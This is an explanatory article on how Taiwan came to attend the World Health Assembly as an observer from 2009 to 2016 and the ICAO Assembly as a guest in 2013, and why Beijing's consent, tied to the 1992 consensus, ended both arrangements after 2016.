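# Taiwan's revocable observer status at the World Health Assembly and ICAO

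## Why does Taiwan need an invitation to attend the World Health Assembly or ICAO?

The World Health Assembly (WHA) is the yearly meeting of member states that governs the World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations (UN) agency for health. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) is the UN agency that sets aviation standards, and its Assembly normally meets every three years. Taiwan, a self-governing island of about 23 million people, belongs to neither organisation, so it has needed invitations to attend their assemblies. It attended the WHA as an observer from 2009 to 2016 and the ICAO Assembly once, as a guest in 2013, but has not been invited to either since. The May 2025 WHA was the ninth in a row to which Taiwan was not invited (Taipei Times, 2025).

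Taiwan needs an invitation because UN agencies give China one seat, and the government in Beijing has held it since the early 1970s. Taiwan's government, which held the seat before then, has not had one since. Beijing regards the island as part of China and opposes giving it a separate seat.

### Members, observers and guests

At the WHA, which meets in Geneva each May, member states decide WHO policy, approve the budget and elect the Director-General. The ICAO Assembly reviews that agency's technical, economic and legal work, according to MercoPress (2013). Between Assemblies, a smaller Council of member states governs ICAO. An amendment that took effect in June 2026 enlarged the Council from 36 seats to 40, according to ATCNews' *International Civil Aviation Organization convenes Extraordinary Assembly* (2026).

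A member state attends by right. WHO's *Rules of Procedure* require the Director-General to send every member notice of a regular session at least sixty days before it opens. The Director-General cannot choose to leave a member out, whoever wins its elections.

Observers may attend and usually speak but cannot vote, and some have a more secure place than others. *The limits of global health diplomacy* (Herington and Lee, 2014) distinguishes three kinds at the WHA: non-member states, which at the time meant only the Holy See; Palestine, which attends under an Assembly resolution; and others, such as the Red Cross federation and the Order of Malta, which the Director-General must invite each year. From 2009, Taiwan held the third and least secure kind of place. The international lawyer Stefan Talmon (2020) points out in *Germany supports Taiwan’s participation in the WHA as an observer* that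 the WHO Constitution makes no provision for observers; the practice developed over the years around a few references in the Assembly's rules. Eight years of yearly invitations therefore give an observer no constitutional right to another.

Taiwan attended the 2013 ICAO Assembly as "Guest of the Council President", a lesser status than formal observer, on a personal invitation that covered only that meeting.

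### How the Republic of China lost its seats

Taiwan's official name is the Republic of China. Its government helped to found the UN, the WHO and ICAO under that name, when it still governed the Chinese mainland. In 1949 Chiang Kai-shek's ruling Nationalist party, the Kuomintang (KMT), lost a civil war to the Communists and retreated to Taiwan. The Communists proclaimed the People's Republic of China in Beijing, and each government claimed to be the only lawful one for all of China.

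For two decades the government on Taiwan kept most of China's seats. By Talmon's figures, it ruled 7 to 15 million people in those years, while the 550 to 890 million on the mainland had no representation in the WHO. The Soviet Union and its allies protested regularly and tried several times to unseat the Nationalist delegation.

On 25 October 1971 the UN General Assembly adopted Resolution 2758 by 76 votes to 35, with 17 abstentions. Secretary-General U Thant sent the text to the Security Council the next day (*Letter dated 26 October 1971 from the Secretary-General*, 1971). The resolution restored the rights of the People's Republic of China in the UN, accepted its envoys as the only lawful ones for China, and expelled "the representatives of Chiang Kai-shek" from the UN and its related organisations. Taipei's delegation walked out that night, and its foreign minister called the decision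 "dangerous nonsense" (CNN, 2021).

The specialised agencies followed the UN's decision. In May 1972 the WHA passed Resolution WHA25.1, which repeats that decision almost word for word, with the WHO in place of the UN. The Republic of China lost its place at ICAO in 1971, and the People's Republic has held the Chinese seat since 1974, according to a 2009 op-ed from the Washington think tank FDD.

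Neither resolution contains the word "Taiwan". Both settle who represents China. Taiwan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs maintains that Resolution 2758 settles nothing else, and the United States denies that it endorses Beijing's claim to the island, according to VOA, the American state broadcaster. Beijing says the resolution confirms that Taiwan is part of the People's Republic. Ban Ki-moon took the same view when, as Secretary-General, he rejected a Taiwanese bid to join the UN, and the United States protested his interpretation, according to Prospect. There is a separate dispute over whether the resolutions also bar Taiwan from being invited as an observer.

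### One China, two parties and a borrowed name

Beijing's one-China principle holds that there is one China, that Taiwan is part of it, and that the People's Republic is its only government. A separate seat for Taiwan in an organization of states would contradict this principle. In Beijing's view, observer status would also contradict it if that status implied that Taiwan was a country.

Taiwan's two main parties respond to this differently. The KMT, which governed the island without interruption until 2000, favours closer ties with Beijing, while the Democratic Progressive Party (DPP) rejects Beijing's claim to Taiwan. In practice, they are divided over the "1992 consensus", a formula under which both sides of the Taiwan Strait belong to one China. The DPP does not accept it. The KMT does, but adds that each side may interpret what "one China" means, which leaves the party free to say that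 the rightful government is the one in Taipei. According to Herington and Lee, Beijing has long treated acceptance of the formula as the condition for any dialogue with a Taiwanese government.

Herington and Lee interviewed nine people close to the campaign and found that the KMT treated a seat at the Assembly as an end in itself, while DPP figures saw it as a step towards recovering Taiwan's international standing. Many of the DPP figures regretted having to settle for observer status. The interviews lean towards the DPP side. Nobody from Beijing agreed to talk, and only one serving official of the later KMT government did, so the account of the KMT's motives rests mostly on its public statements.

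Taiwan also needed a name under which to attend. "Republic of China" expresses a rival claim to the Chinese state and "Taiwan" suggests a separate country, but "Chinese Taipei" does neither. That name dates from a 1981 settlement in the International Olympic Committee, and Taiwan later used it in the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (Ping-Kuei Chen, *Universal Participation Without Taiwan?*, 2018). Taiwanese governments did not particularly like the name, but it had worked elsewhere, and Taiwan eventually attended both the WHA and the ICAO Assembly under it.

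### The failed bids of 1997 to 2008

Taiwan's government began trying to return to the UN system in 1993 and turned to the WHO in 1997. A medical association, the Foundation of Medical Professionals Alliance in Taiwan, had been lobbying for a place there since 1995, but the government showed little interest at first because it did not think it needed the WHO's professional help. According to Chen, it changed its mind largely for strategic reasons. Health was a humanitarian subject, so refusing Taiwan would look bad. The WHA's rules also left a grey area. The Assembly already admitted observers as different as the Holy See, Palestine and the Red Cross, so Taiwan might get in without anyone having to rule on its status. Success there would also set an example for other agencies.

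Taiwan could not propose its own invitation, so each year one or more of the small states that still recognised it, often Paraguay or Gambia, asked the WHA to add an agenda item inviting Taiwan as an observer. The General Committee, which recommends what the agenda should contain, advised against adding the item, typically on the ground that WHA25.1 had already settled who represented China. The full Assembly agreed, in most years without a vote.

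In 1997 even the United States endorsed Beijing's argument that only the Chinese government could apply on Taiwan's behalf, according to Talmon. By 2001 it had switched to Taiwan's side, and Japan followed. The table draws on Chen's record of the bids.

| Year | Name in the proposal | Request | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | Republic of China (Taiwan) | Observer | 19 for, 128 against |
| 1998–2000 | Republic of China (Taiwan) | Observer | No vote |
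| 2001 | Taiwan (Republic of China) | Observer | No vote |
| 2002 | Taiwan | Observer | No vote |
| 2003 | Health authorities of Taiwan | Observer | No vote |
| 2004 | Taiwan | Observer | 25 for, 133 against |
| 2005 | Taiwan, health entity | Observer | No vote |
| 2006 | Taiwan | Observer | No vote |
| 2007 | Taiwan | Full membership | 17 for, over 70% of members against |
| 2008 | Taiwan | Observer | No vote |

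Taipei tried different names to find one that other governments could accept. Its biggest concession was "health entity," which describes a body that runs hospitals and tracks diseases and makes no claim about statehood. The DPP, the party less inclined to compromise, offered this name after taking power under President Chen Shui-bian, who was elected in 2000, but it did not change the outcome.

Two epidemics gave the campaign a concrete public health argument. In 1998 an enterovirus outbreak killed 78 people in Taiwan, and health authorities there found they could not get help directly from the WHO. SARS (severe acute respiratory syndrome), a new and often fatal disease, reached Taiwan in 2003. Chen reports 346 laboratory-confirmed cases, 73 deaths and about 150,000 people in quarantine. Herington and Lee report 680 cases and 81 deaths, as the totals depend on how a case is defined. Taiwan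 asked the WHO for help, but according to Chen, its experts did not arrive for 50 days because Beijing had not authorised the visit.

Until then, claims that exclusion caused harm had rested mostly on argument. Now Taiwan could point to a dated request, a delay and a political reason for the delay, during an outbreak that was spreading between countries by air travel. Other countries also had a self-interested reason to support Taiwan's case, since a disease left unchecked there would spread abroad. European Union members began to press for Taiwan's inclusion in WHO working groups and technical meetings, under the label "meaningful participation".

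It is less clear how much WHO help would have changed the outcome. Herington and Lee's interviewees thought Taiwan had coped relatively well on its own, and its health officials considered WHO's expertise useful but not essential. SARS did not win Taiwan many votes either. At the 2004 Assembly, a year after the outbreak, Taiwan had six more supporters than in 1997 and five more opponents. Officials of friendly governments accepted the health argument in private, but few would press it in a formal meeting, where it became a dispute about China.

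Taiwan's one success in these years came in 2005, when WHO members were revising the International Health Regulations (IHR), the binding rules on reporting and responding to outbreaks. Through an ally, Taiwan obtained a clause making "universal application" a goal of the rules, which gave it grounds to argue that they should cover Taiwan. But in the same year Beijing signed a confidential memorandum with the WHO's Secretariat. Under it, Taiwanese experts who wanted to attend a technical meeting had to apply five weeks ahead and wait for approval from China's health ministry. Between 2005 and 2008 they got into 21 of roughly a thousand such meetings.

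Chen Shui-bian concluded that Taiwan's modest requests had achieved nothing. On 11 April 2007 he wrote to the WHO Director-General, Margaret Chan, applying for full membership under the name "Taiwan". Allies had already used that name in several earlier proposals, but the request for membership was new, and it meant asking the WHO to treat Taiwan as a state. The Secretariat refused, saying that Taiwan was not a sovereign state and so could not apply.

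The president gave his reasons a month later, according to the transcript *President Chen's Video Press Conference with Media Professionals in Taipei And Geneva* (Taiwan's Office of the President, 2007). He said the memorandum had made "meaningful participation" meaningless. He also argued that the WHA's rules entitled an applicant for membership to an invitation as an observer while it waited, so even a hopeless application might allow Taiwan to attend. As a precedent he cited East Germany, which he said applied in 1968, attended as an observer in 1972 and became a member in 1973. Talmon disputes the 1972 attendance, writing that East Germany could not send observers until its admission in May 1973.

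The United States and Japan, which had backed observer status, voted against membership. Of the 25 states that recognised Taiwan, only 17 voted in favour. Most of the others were absent or had no right to vote, Haiti abstained, and Costa Rica voted against, though its delegate later said he had misunderstood the question. Chen takes the vote as proof that strong claims to sovereignty scare off even long-standing supporters. The figures support him, but they are little help in judging whether a softer claim would have won, since ten years of softer claims had also failed.

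In 2008 Taiwan went back to asking for observer status, and Washington and Tokyo again supported it. On 19 May the Assembly refused for the twelfth year running, on the ground that Beijing was responsible for health on the island (Nebehay and Lynn, *Taiwan*, Reuters, 2008). The KMT returned to power in Taipei that year under Ma Ying-jeou, who accepted the 1992 consensus, and in April 2009 the Director-General invited "Chinese Taipei" to observe. Che-ming Yang, who ran international cooperation at Taiwan's health department during the changeover, concluded in *The Road to Observer Status in the World Health Assembly* that political questions can be resolved only through political processes, whatever the legal analysis.

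## How did Taiwan get its World Health Assembly seat, and what did the seat allow?

Taiwan got its seat through talks between Beijing and Ma Ying-jeou's government. The WHO's Director-General then sent a one-year invitation, which she renewed every spring until 2016. The seat let Taiwan's health minister attend and address the Assembly. It gave Taiwanese experts little access to the WHO's technical work during the rest of the year, because the 2005 memorandum between the WHO and China still governed that access.

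### The 2005 memorandum

The WHO Secretariat and China signed the memorandum on 14 May 2005 and have never published it. Outsiders know its contents from an implementation document that later became public, and from the KMT, then in opposition. Chang Jung-kung, a KMT spokesman, obtained an account from Chinese officials two weeks after the signing and described it to the Taipei Times. The Secretariat could invite Taiwanese medical experts to technical activities as individuals, who could "if necessary" say they came from "Taiwan, China". It could also send staff to the island, and would send experts as soon as possible if a serious outbreak required them.

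On paper, the agreement improved on the arrangements during the SARS outbreak, when Taiwan waited weeks for WHO experts. China's health minister, Gao Qiang, called it "a big gift to our Taiwan compatriots", according to China Daily's *Beijing okays technical cooperation between WHO and Taiwan* (2005). Beijing had not told Taiwan's government about the agreement in advance, and announced it just after the Assembly rejected Taiwan's ninth bid for observer status.

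Before 2005, Taiwanese health officials attended some technical meetings as advisers to the WHO, case by case. From 2005 they could attend only in a personal capacity and with Beijing's approval, which the WHO had to seek through China's delegation in Geneva. Herington and Lee add that Article 7 excluded Taiwanese officials with the civil-service rank of director-general or above. This barred the head of Taiwan's Centers for Disease Control (CDC), the person the WHO would most need to reach in an epidemic.

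Herington and Lee think Beijing wanted to prevent a direct link between the Secretariat and a Taiwanese contact office under the revised IHR. American diplomats described the memorandum at the time as part of a bargain that would bring Taiwan into the IHR. When they heard that Taipei had a copy and might publish it, they urged its foreign ministry not to because publication could wreck the deal, according to a cable from the American Institute in Taiwan (2005), Washington's unofficial embassy in Taipei. The two accounts are compatible if Beijing demanded control over the WHO's Taiwanese contacts in exchange for letting the regulations apply to Taiwan at all.

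Beijing still defended the system fifteen years later. In May 2020, foreign ministry spokesman Zhao Lijian said Taiwanese experts could join technical activities smoothly under the one-China principle, according to The Star's *China's Foreign Ministry underlines one-China principle on WHO affairs* (2020). His claim does not fit the early record, since Taiwanese experts attended about 2 percent of the WHO's technical meetings between 2005 and 2008.

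### From Ma's election to the fax of April 2009

Ma took office in May 2008, and his government presented a place at the Assembly as what Duchâtel (2009) calls a "litmus test" of whether Beijing would reciprocate his friendlier policy. American cables later released by WikiLeaks record much of the bargaining, and Shih Hsiu-chuan (2011) used them to reconstruct the first months in *Leaked cables cast doubt on president's WHA claims*. In October 2008 Wang Yi, who ran Beijing's Taiwan Affairs Office, told visiting American academics that the Director-General could invite Taiwan to "participate", but that this would not make Taiwan a "legal observer".

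In November the former vice-president Lien Chan, Ma's envoy to a summit in Peru, raised the subject with China's president, Hu Jintao. Hu suggested that Taiwan send someone to talk, and pointed to a forum the KMT held with the Chinese Communist Party. Wang was encouraging on the sidelines of that forum in December, according to the American Institute in Taiwan's *Senior KMT Officials Discuss KMT-CCP Cross-Strait Economic Forum, WHO Issue* (2008). On 31 December Hu publicly endorsed Taiwan's "reasonable participation" in international organisations.

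Beijing still hesitated. In another cable from the American Institute in Taiwan (2009), Ma said this was because any concession to a KMT government might later benefit the DPP. Beijing also feared that a place at the WHO would be "the first domino", a precedent that would weaken its claim to be China's only representative.

The IHR came first. In a letter dated 2 January 2009, Bernard Kean of the Director-General's office offered Taiwan a place in the network through which the WHO and governments exchange outbreak warnings. Taiwan CDC's *WHO agrees to include Taiwan in the implementation of IHR* (2009) lists five measures:

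- The WHO would accept a Taiwanese point of contact.
- That office and the Secretariat's own contact point could communicate directly.
- Taiwan would get a password to the secure website on which the WHO shares information about outbreaks.
- If an international health emergency arose in Taiwan, the WHO would send experts and invite Taiwanese representatives to the relevant emergency committees.
- Taiwan could propose one expert for the IHR roster.

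Steve Kuo, the CDC's director, welcomed the offer but maintained that it was no replacement for observer status.

By March both sides were openly hopeful. Wang told Chinese television that he was "cautiously optimistic", because both sides now opposed Taiwanese independence and upheld the 1992 consensus. Ma told reporters that he would accept the name "Chinese Taipei". He and his national security adviser, Su Chi, also told American officials they would accept a yearly invitation, knowing that Beijing might refuse a benefit that a later DPP government could inherit. The American Institute in Taiwan's *Government Tight-Lipped as Rumors of WHA Observer Deal Swirl* (2009) recorded this two weeks before the invitation arrived. That week, the Taipei Times (2009) reported the DPP's warning that a yearly arrangement would make Taiwan's attendance subject to Beijing's approval.

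The same cable lists three ways Taiwan might attend. The Director-General could invite it directly, the Assembly could pass a resolution, or Beijing could include Taiwanese officials in its own delegation. Beijing had offered the last option before, but no Taiwanese government could accept it. Local analysts expected a direct invitation, which both sides would find easiest to defend.

The invitation arrived by fax at nine in the evening on 28 April 2009. In it, WHO Director-General Margaret Chan invited "the Department of Health, Chinese Taipei" to observe that year's Assembly and addressed the department's head, Yeh Ching-chuan, as "minister". Yeh consulted President Ma and accepted the next day, according to the Taipei Times (2009).

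### Who decided, and did health matter?

Taiwanese ministers denied that Beijing had arranged the invitation. Yeh attributed it to direct communication with the WHO, and Andrew Hsia, the vice-minister of foreign affairs, said there had been "no secret deals" and that the status came without conditions. Thomas Abraham, the WHO's spokesman, contradicted them within days. He told Taiwan's Central News Agency (CNA) that the WHO had taken no part in any negotiation and that Chan had issued the invitation only after hearing the result of talks between the two sides, which had also agreed on the name. The Taipei Times carried his remarks on 2 May.

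Other evidence supports Abraham. China Daily's *Ministry* (2009) reports that China's health ministry confirmed the two sides had held talks on the subject. Eric Chu, a confidant of Ma, told American diplomats that Taipei and Beijing had settled the matter several weeks earlier. The American Institute in Taiwan's *Taiwan Announces Breakthrough Agreement on WHA* (2009) records that Hsia gave the same diplomats a more modest version of the official line. Beijing was telling foreign capitals that the invitation had come at its request, which Hsia called not entirely accurate because Kuo had written to the WHO in March asking to attend. But Taiwan had asked in some form every year since 1997, and this time Beijing's answer was different. Ma himself listed the goodwill of the "mainland authorities" among the causes.

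Herington and Lee asked how much health arguments had helped Taiwan gain the seat. They studied the campaign from 2000 to 2011 and interviewed nine of the 34 people they approached, none of them from Beijing. The medical association that had lobbied for the seat since the 1990s helped find the interviewees, which further biased the sample. They tried to correct for this with official statements, WHO records and press reports.

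They conclude that health arguments built the case for Taiwan and kept it before the Assembly, but cross-Strait politics decided the outcome. This conclusion depends little on the interviews, because friendly governments had accepted the health case for years without result, and Beijing changed its position within a year of the KMT's return to power.

Herington and Lee also think that health itself played a part. They point out that Taiwan got into the WHA but no other part of the UN system, and that no agreement came in the 1990s, when relations were fairly good. The comparison with other agencies is weaker than it looks, because they say ICAO remained closed to Taiwan, although Taiwan had attended its Assembly as a guest the year before their article appeared.

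Jacques deLisle (2009), in *Taiwan in the World Health Assembly*, gives more specific reasons why the WHA was a favourable place to start. China's secrecy over SARS had won Taiwan unusual sympathy abroad, and swine flu was spreading as the 2009 session approached. The Assembly, the WHO's governing body, also has a different name from the organisation, so Beijing could avoid the headline "Taiwan in WHO". Because the Assembly meets once a year, Beijing could let the arrangement lapse at each session, whereas in a permanent body it would have had to act to change Taiwan's role.

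### What delegates could do in Geneva

Taiwan's delegates could speak in the Assembly, sit in on its committees, attend side meetings and lobby member states, but they could not vote. The 2009 delegation was to include eleven health officials and three outside medical experts. It sat behind a plate reading "Chinese Taipei". Yeh addressed the Assembly on 19 May, according to Taiwan Review's *More Than Just a Meeting* (2010). His successor, Yaung Chih-liang, spoke for five minutes in English the following year and was the last representative to speak, the Taipei Times reported.

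Access to other ministers probably mattered as much as the speeches. Beijing objected to foreign governments dealing with Taiwanese officials of vice-ministerial rank or above, but the Assembly gave them a place to meet despite that objection. In 2011 Taiwan's health minister, Chiu Wen-ta, met the US health secretary, Kathleen Sebelius, on the sidelines to discuss possible joint projects.

Taiwan's right to attend ended with each session, so it needed a new invitation every year. Members must have at least 60 days' notice of a session. Taiwan had 20 days' notice in 2009, 56 in 2010, when Chan sent the invitation on 22 March, and 47 in 2013, when she sent it on 3 April. The Taipei Times (2013) described the arrangement as "subject to annual renewal with China's consent". According to Talmon, the last invitation letter, for the 2016 session, cited the one-China principle.

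### What changed in the technical work

Ma's government claimed practical gains from the new arrangements. Johnny Chiang (2010), its information minister, wrote that communication with the WHO had become smooth, that Taiwanese experts had attended meetings on the H1N1 swine flu pandemic, and that the WHO had helped Taiwan obtain the virus stock it needed to make vaccine. In 2011 Taiwan also received radiation readings after the accident at Japan's Fukushima nuclear plant. It is hard to credit the seat itself with much of the benefit, because much of this information came through the IHR contact point, which Taiwan had gained four months before its seat.

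Chiang also conceded that Taiwan still could not take part in the full range of WHO activities. In 2010, Taiwan's government complained in Scoop's *WHO* that Taiwan had to apply separately for every meeting, often at short notice, and had no place in the WHO's regional office for the Western Pacific.

In 2011, Taiwan applied to join 21 WHO working panels and technical activities. The WHO approved eight, rejected nine and did not answer four, according to a US State Department report to Congress that relied on Taiwanese data (Shih 2012, *US questions WHO's name for Taiwan*). The eight approvals were somewhat more than the average of about five meetings a year that Taiwanese experts had attended between 2005 and 2008, but still a tiny share of what the WHO held.

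Taiwan also had trouble giving help. It offered US$5 million for vaccination during the H1N1 outbreak, but the WHO declined because it would not accept Taiwan's payment terms. In 2013, after Taiwan had attended four Assemblies, the United States still called Taiwan's access to working groups and technical activities "unsatisfactory".

### "Taiwan, Province of China"

A confidential memo leaked in 2011 showed how the WHO handled Taiwan internally. Anne Marie Worning, the executive director of Chan's office, had sent senior WHO officials the memo about applying the IHR to "the Taiwan Province of China" on 14 September 2010. The DPP legislator Kuan Bi-ling released it on 9 May 2011, a week before that year's Assembly. The WHO confirmed that it was genuine, according to the Taipei Times (2011).

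Worning told staff to use that name and to list information about Taiwan under China, "not separately as if they referred to a state". The contact system was based on an arrangement that China's mission in Geneva had communicated to Chan. The arrangement allowed "certain interactions and communications" with health authorities in Taipei. The WHO's technical units had to send messages for the Taiwanese contact point through a WHO contact point, who would consult the official in charge of the 2005 memorandum where necessary, the Taipei Times (2011) reported a week later. Under another passage, Taiwan "cannot be party to the IHR" (Chao, 2011, *Memo says Taiwan not a party to IHR*).

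Ma's government had presented the contact system as a direct line to the WHO, so the memo embarrassed it. The Taipei Times reported that Ma questioned in a May 2009 interview whether the 2005 memorandum existed, although his party's spokesman had described its contents to the press four years earlier. Worning's instructions show that the 2005 memorandum was still in force.

Accounts differ on how the label came to light. Herington and Lee write that the WHO told the Taiwanese delegation in 2011, and again in 2012, that its title would change. Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan continues to protest WHO name dispute* (2012) and Shih's 2012 article both date the memo to September 2011. Chiu Wen-ta's protest letter to Chan of 14 May 2011 is better evidence. Chiu (2011) dates the memo to 14 September 2010, calls it "leaked", and complains that the WHO altered the name without Taiwan's "consent and knowledge".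 The delegation's title at the Assembly did not change, since the 2016 invitation still went to "Chinese Taipei".

The label predated 2010. In May of that year, four months before Worning's memo, former vice-minister of foreign affairs Michael Kau told the DPP that WHO documents still listed Taiwan under China. A foreign ministry official admitted that parts of the WHO's website did so, according to the Taipei Times. The WHO had apparently been calling the delegation "Chinese Taipei" at the Assembly while listing Taiwan as a province of China throughout its files.

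It is unclear when Taipei learned of the memo. Ma said he had heard of it only recently. Shen Lyu-shun, a deputy foreign minister, acknowledged that his ministry had known about it but would not say for how long, and did not explain why it had not protested at once, according to CNA's *Taiwan Protests Against WHO's Denigration* (2011).

DPP legislators wanted the delegation to stay home. The government sent it anyway, and its spokesman, Philip Yang, asked how anyone could catch tiger cubs without entering the tiger's lair. In Geneva, Chiu handed the WHO's legal counsel his letter of protest, which also thanked Chan for inviting him. Four months later, the WHO had not replied.

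The name also had practical effects. The State Department found that the dispute had "severely hampered" efforts to involve Taiwan in the IHR. The WHO listed Taiwanese ports under China, and some messages to Taiwanese experts arrived late because they had gone through Beijing or its mission in Geneva. Steve Shia, a spokesman for Taiwan's foreign ministry, replied that Taiwan had never used Beijing as a channel to the WHO, but conceded that the WHO "probably" spoke to China before it contacted Taiwan.

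### Near-member or NGO?

The KMT and the DPP disagreed about what Taiwan had won. Ma's KMT government held that Taiwan had everything a member had except a vote. It considered the yearly invitation a formality that applied to every observer, and a deputy foreign minister expected Taiwan to return "almost as a matter of course". The DPP thought Taiwan had been given a place on Beijing's terms, with the standing of a non-governmental organisation (NGO). Taiwan did share its observer category with the Order of Malta and two Red Cross groups.

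Yaung answered the NGO comparison in 2010 by asking whether the WHO would call him "minister" in his invitation if Taiwan were not an independent sovereign state (Taipei Times, 2010). The title cannot prove sovereignty, since the WHO's own staff were filing Taiwan under China, but it was a real concession. The 2005 memorandum had excluded officials well below a minister's rank, and before the invitation a Singaporean diplomat in Taipei had suggested that Beijing would probably accept Yeh if he came in some capacity other than minister. The American Institute in Taiwan called the title the only real surprise in the letter.

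The KMT was therefore closer to the truth about how Taiwan was treated during the Assembly, while the DPP was closer on how long that treatment would last. Abraham had linked the invitation to the improved relationship between the two sides and suggested that it might continue as long as the improvement did. Twu Shiing-jer, a DPP legislator and former health minister, argued that other countries would also have less reason to help Taiwan if they thought its place depended on Beijing. William Lai and Tsai Ing-wen, who both later became president, were also critics. Lai, then a legislator, asked in 2009 whether the KMT had secretly accepted a one-China framework and a yearly review. Tsai, then the DPP's leader, warned after the 2011 leak that it would be damaging if this became Taiwan's normal way into international organisations.

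The KMT hoped the arrangement would become a model. The day after the fax, Hsia told American diplomats that using it elsewhere was "worth studying", and mentioned ICAO and the International Maritime Organization. DeLisle was doubtful. Both bodies regularly deal with territorial jurisdiction, which is much closer to statehood than public health is, and Chinese officials had stressed during the talks that each organisation would need its own agreement.

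## Why did Taiwan attend the ICAO Assembly only once?

Taiwan attended the ICAO Assembly in 2013 because Beijing asked the president of ICAO's Council to invite it. Beijing did not ask again after the DPP took office in 2016. Taiwan also had fewer chances to attend the ICAO Assembly than the WHA. The WHA meets every year, but only two regular sessions of the ICAO Assembly fell within Ma Ying-jeou's eight years as president. His government began campaigning for a place in 2009, missed the 2010 session and attended the next one. By the session after that, the DPP's Tsai Ing-wen was president.

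### A guest instead of an observer

Rule 5 of ICAO's *Standing Rules of Procedure of the Assembly* (2008) lets the Council or the Assembly invite observers from international organisations and from "non-Contracting States", meaning countries outside the convention that created ICAO. Rule 25 lets observers take part in the Assembly's public deliberations without a vote. Many organisations qualify, and ICAO's list of those it may invite runs from UN programmes to NGOs.

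Taiwan did not fit comfortably into either category. Calling it a "non-Contracting State" would have implied that it was a state, which Beijing denies, and it is not an international organisation. Jean Shen, who ran Taiwan's Civil Aeronautics Administration (CAA), said ICAO's members had not agreed to admit Taiwan in either category but thought its presence necessary for aviation safety. She called the solution "very creative" (Shan, 2013, *Taiwan invited to ICAO meet as guest*).

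The Council's president, Roberto Kobeh González, sent a letter inviting "experts or officials of your Administration as my guests" to attend in Montreal. Taiwan's government announced the letter on 13 September 2013, eleven days before the session opened. Because the invitation was personal, neither the Council nor the Assembly had to decide formally on Taiwan's status.

Vanessa Shih, a deputy foreign minister, said the invitation was more or less the same as an observer's. It may have given similar access, since Shen expected to attend meetings, collect the latest safety standards and talk to other countries' regulators. But the legal position was different, because Rules 5 and 25 don't mention guests and so gave Shen's delegation no right to join a debate.

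The name caused a separate argument in Taipei. Kobeh addressed his letter to the "Chinese Taipei Civil Aeronautics Administration". Kuan Bi-ling, the DPP legislator who had released the WHO's internal memo two years earlier, pointed out that the WHA invitations went to the "Department of Health, Chinese Taipei". She argued that without the comma, the name could refer to a local aviation office in a Chinese city called Taipei. According to the Taipei Times, she also accused the foreign ministry of inflating "my guests" into "special VIP guests" in its announcement. The ministry replied that "Chinese Taipei" was an accepted name that did not lower the country's status.

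Kuan's reading of the comma was strained, but her complaint about the ministry's language was fair. Shen and her delegation entered the hall on 24 September wearing badges that read "Guest" and "Chinese Taipei CAA". The group numbered nine, according to Taiwan Today, a Taiwanese government publication.

### Washington's request and Beijing's counter-offer

The United States had asked for Taiwan to attend the ICAO Assembly as an observer, not just as a guest. The U.S. Congress' *Public Law 113–17* (2013) directed the secretary of state to develop a strategy for obtaining observer status and to report to Congress within 30 days. It also directed the American mission to ICAO to officially request that status and lobby other members to support it. These instructions covered later Assemblies as well as the one in 2013.

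Congress cited Taiwan's seat at the WHA as a precedent. The law's findings state that Taiwan gained the seat after an earlier American law and "subsequent advocacy by the United States". The order of events is correct, but the findings omit the talks between Beijing and Taipei that came just before the WHA invitation.

President Barack Obama signed the law on 12 July and weakened it the same day. *Statement on Signing Legislation Concerning the Participation of Taiwan* (Obama, 2013) supported Taiwan's participation in ICAO but objected that Congress could not order the secretary of state to undertake particular diplomatic initiatives. Obama said he would choose the measures himself and interpret the law as consistent with America's own "one China" policy.

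Beijing objected anyway. Foreign ministry spokeswoman Hua Chunying said on 16 July that Taiwan's participation in international organisations was an internal Chinese affair and that no foreign government should interfere, according to Xinhua's *China opposes US legislation on Taiwan's ICAO bid* (2013). China also complained directly to Washington, according to the Star Tribune's *China angry at US for expressing support for Taiwan's observer bid* (2013).

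Two months later Kobeh sent his letter, and once the Assembly had opened he told Taiwanese reporters that he had invited Taiwan "at the suggestion of the government of China". Taiwan's foreign minister, David Lin, confirmed this when legislators asked him about it. Washington had proposed that Taiwan attend as an observer, Beijing had opposed this and suggested that it attend as a guest instead, and everyone had accepted the compromise, the Taipei Times reported.

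Chinese officials publicly acknowledged their part in the invitation. China's aviation authority said the two sides had discussed the matter beforehand, on the precondition that Taiwan's presence would not create "two Chinas" or "one China, one Taiwan", according to China Daily's *Taiwan invited to attend civil aviation assembly* (2013). Yang Yi, a spokesman for Beijing's Taiwan Affairs Office, said the form of the invitation "reflects our goodwill to our Taiwanese compatriots".

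It is harder to judge how much the American pressure contributed. Lin's account suggests that Beijing was responding to an American proposal, and Beijing may have offered Taiwan a place as a guest to head off a formal request for observer status. But the subject had come up between Taipei and Beijing before the law existed. Lien Chan, a former vice-president, had raised the WHA with Hu Jintao at an Asia-Pacific summit in 2008, and at the 2012 summit he asked Hu to show goodwill over ICAO. Shih credited the 2012 meeting with producing "a favorable situation", and also thanked the United States, the European Union and Taiwan's allies.

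Washington settled for the lesser status, and the American Institute in Taiwan (2013) welcomed the invitation and praised the flexibility of Kobeh and ICAO's members. Singapore's Ministry of Foreign Affairs also welcomed it in *MFA Spokesman's Comments in response to Taiwan's presence at the 38th Session* (2013), as helpful to cross-Strait relations "under the 'One China' policy".

The DPP thought the arrangement set a bad precedent. Lin Chia-lung, a DPP legislator, said Kobeh had told the world that invitations to Taiwan must go through China. The foreign minister assured Lin that Taiwan would not use the arrangement to enter other organisations. "It's not an established model," he said. He added that Taiwan would keep seeking observer status at ICAO, and that the visit was a first step towards it.

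### The refusal of 2016

Tsai took office in May 2016, four months before the next Assembly. Her government wrote to ICAO on 3 August that Taiwan wanted to attend. The next day the Mainland Affairs Council, the ministry that handles relations with Beijing, raised the matter with its Chinese counterpart. This approach shows that Tsai's government also thought it needed Beijing's agreement, though it asked for attendance "with no strings attached". The council later said that Beijing had "flatly rejected" the request.

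Taiwan's government also made a legal case in *Taiwan's Meaningful Participation in the ICAO Assembly (Summary)* (2016), a press release printed by SKNVibes, a news site in one of its Caribbean allies. The government cited Rule 5 and noted that more than 40 states and organisations had sent observers to each recent Assembly. It did not say which of the rule's two categories Taiwan belonged to, and the difficulty of placing Taiwan in either had made it a guest in 2013.

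In mid-September, Taiwan Affairs Office spokesman Ma Xiaoguang said the two sides had to negotiate any participation on the basis of the one-China principle. According to Luo (2016), in *Taiwan not invited to aviation meeting*, earlier arrangements had been possible because both sides accepted the 1992 consensus, which Tsai's government had yet to recognise.

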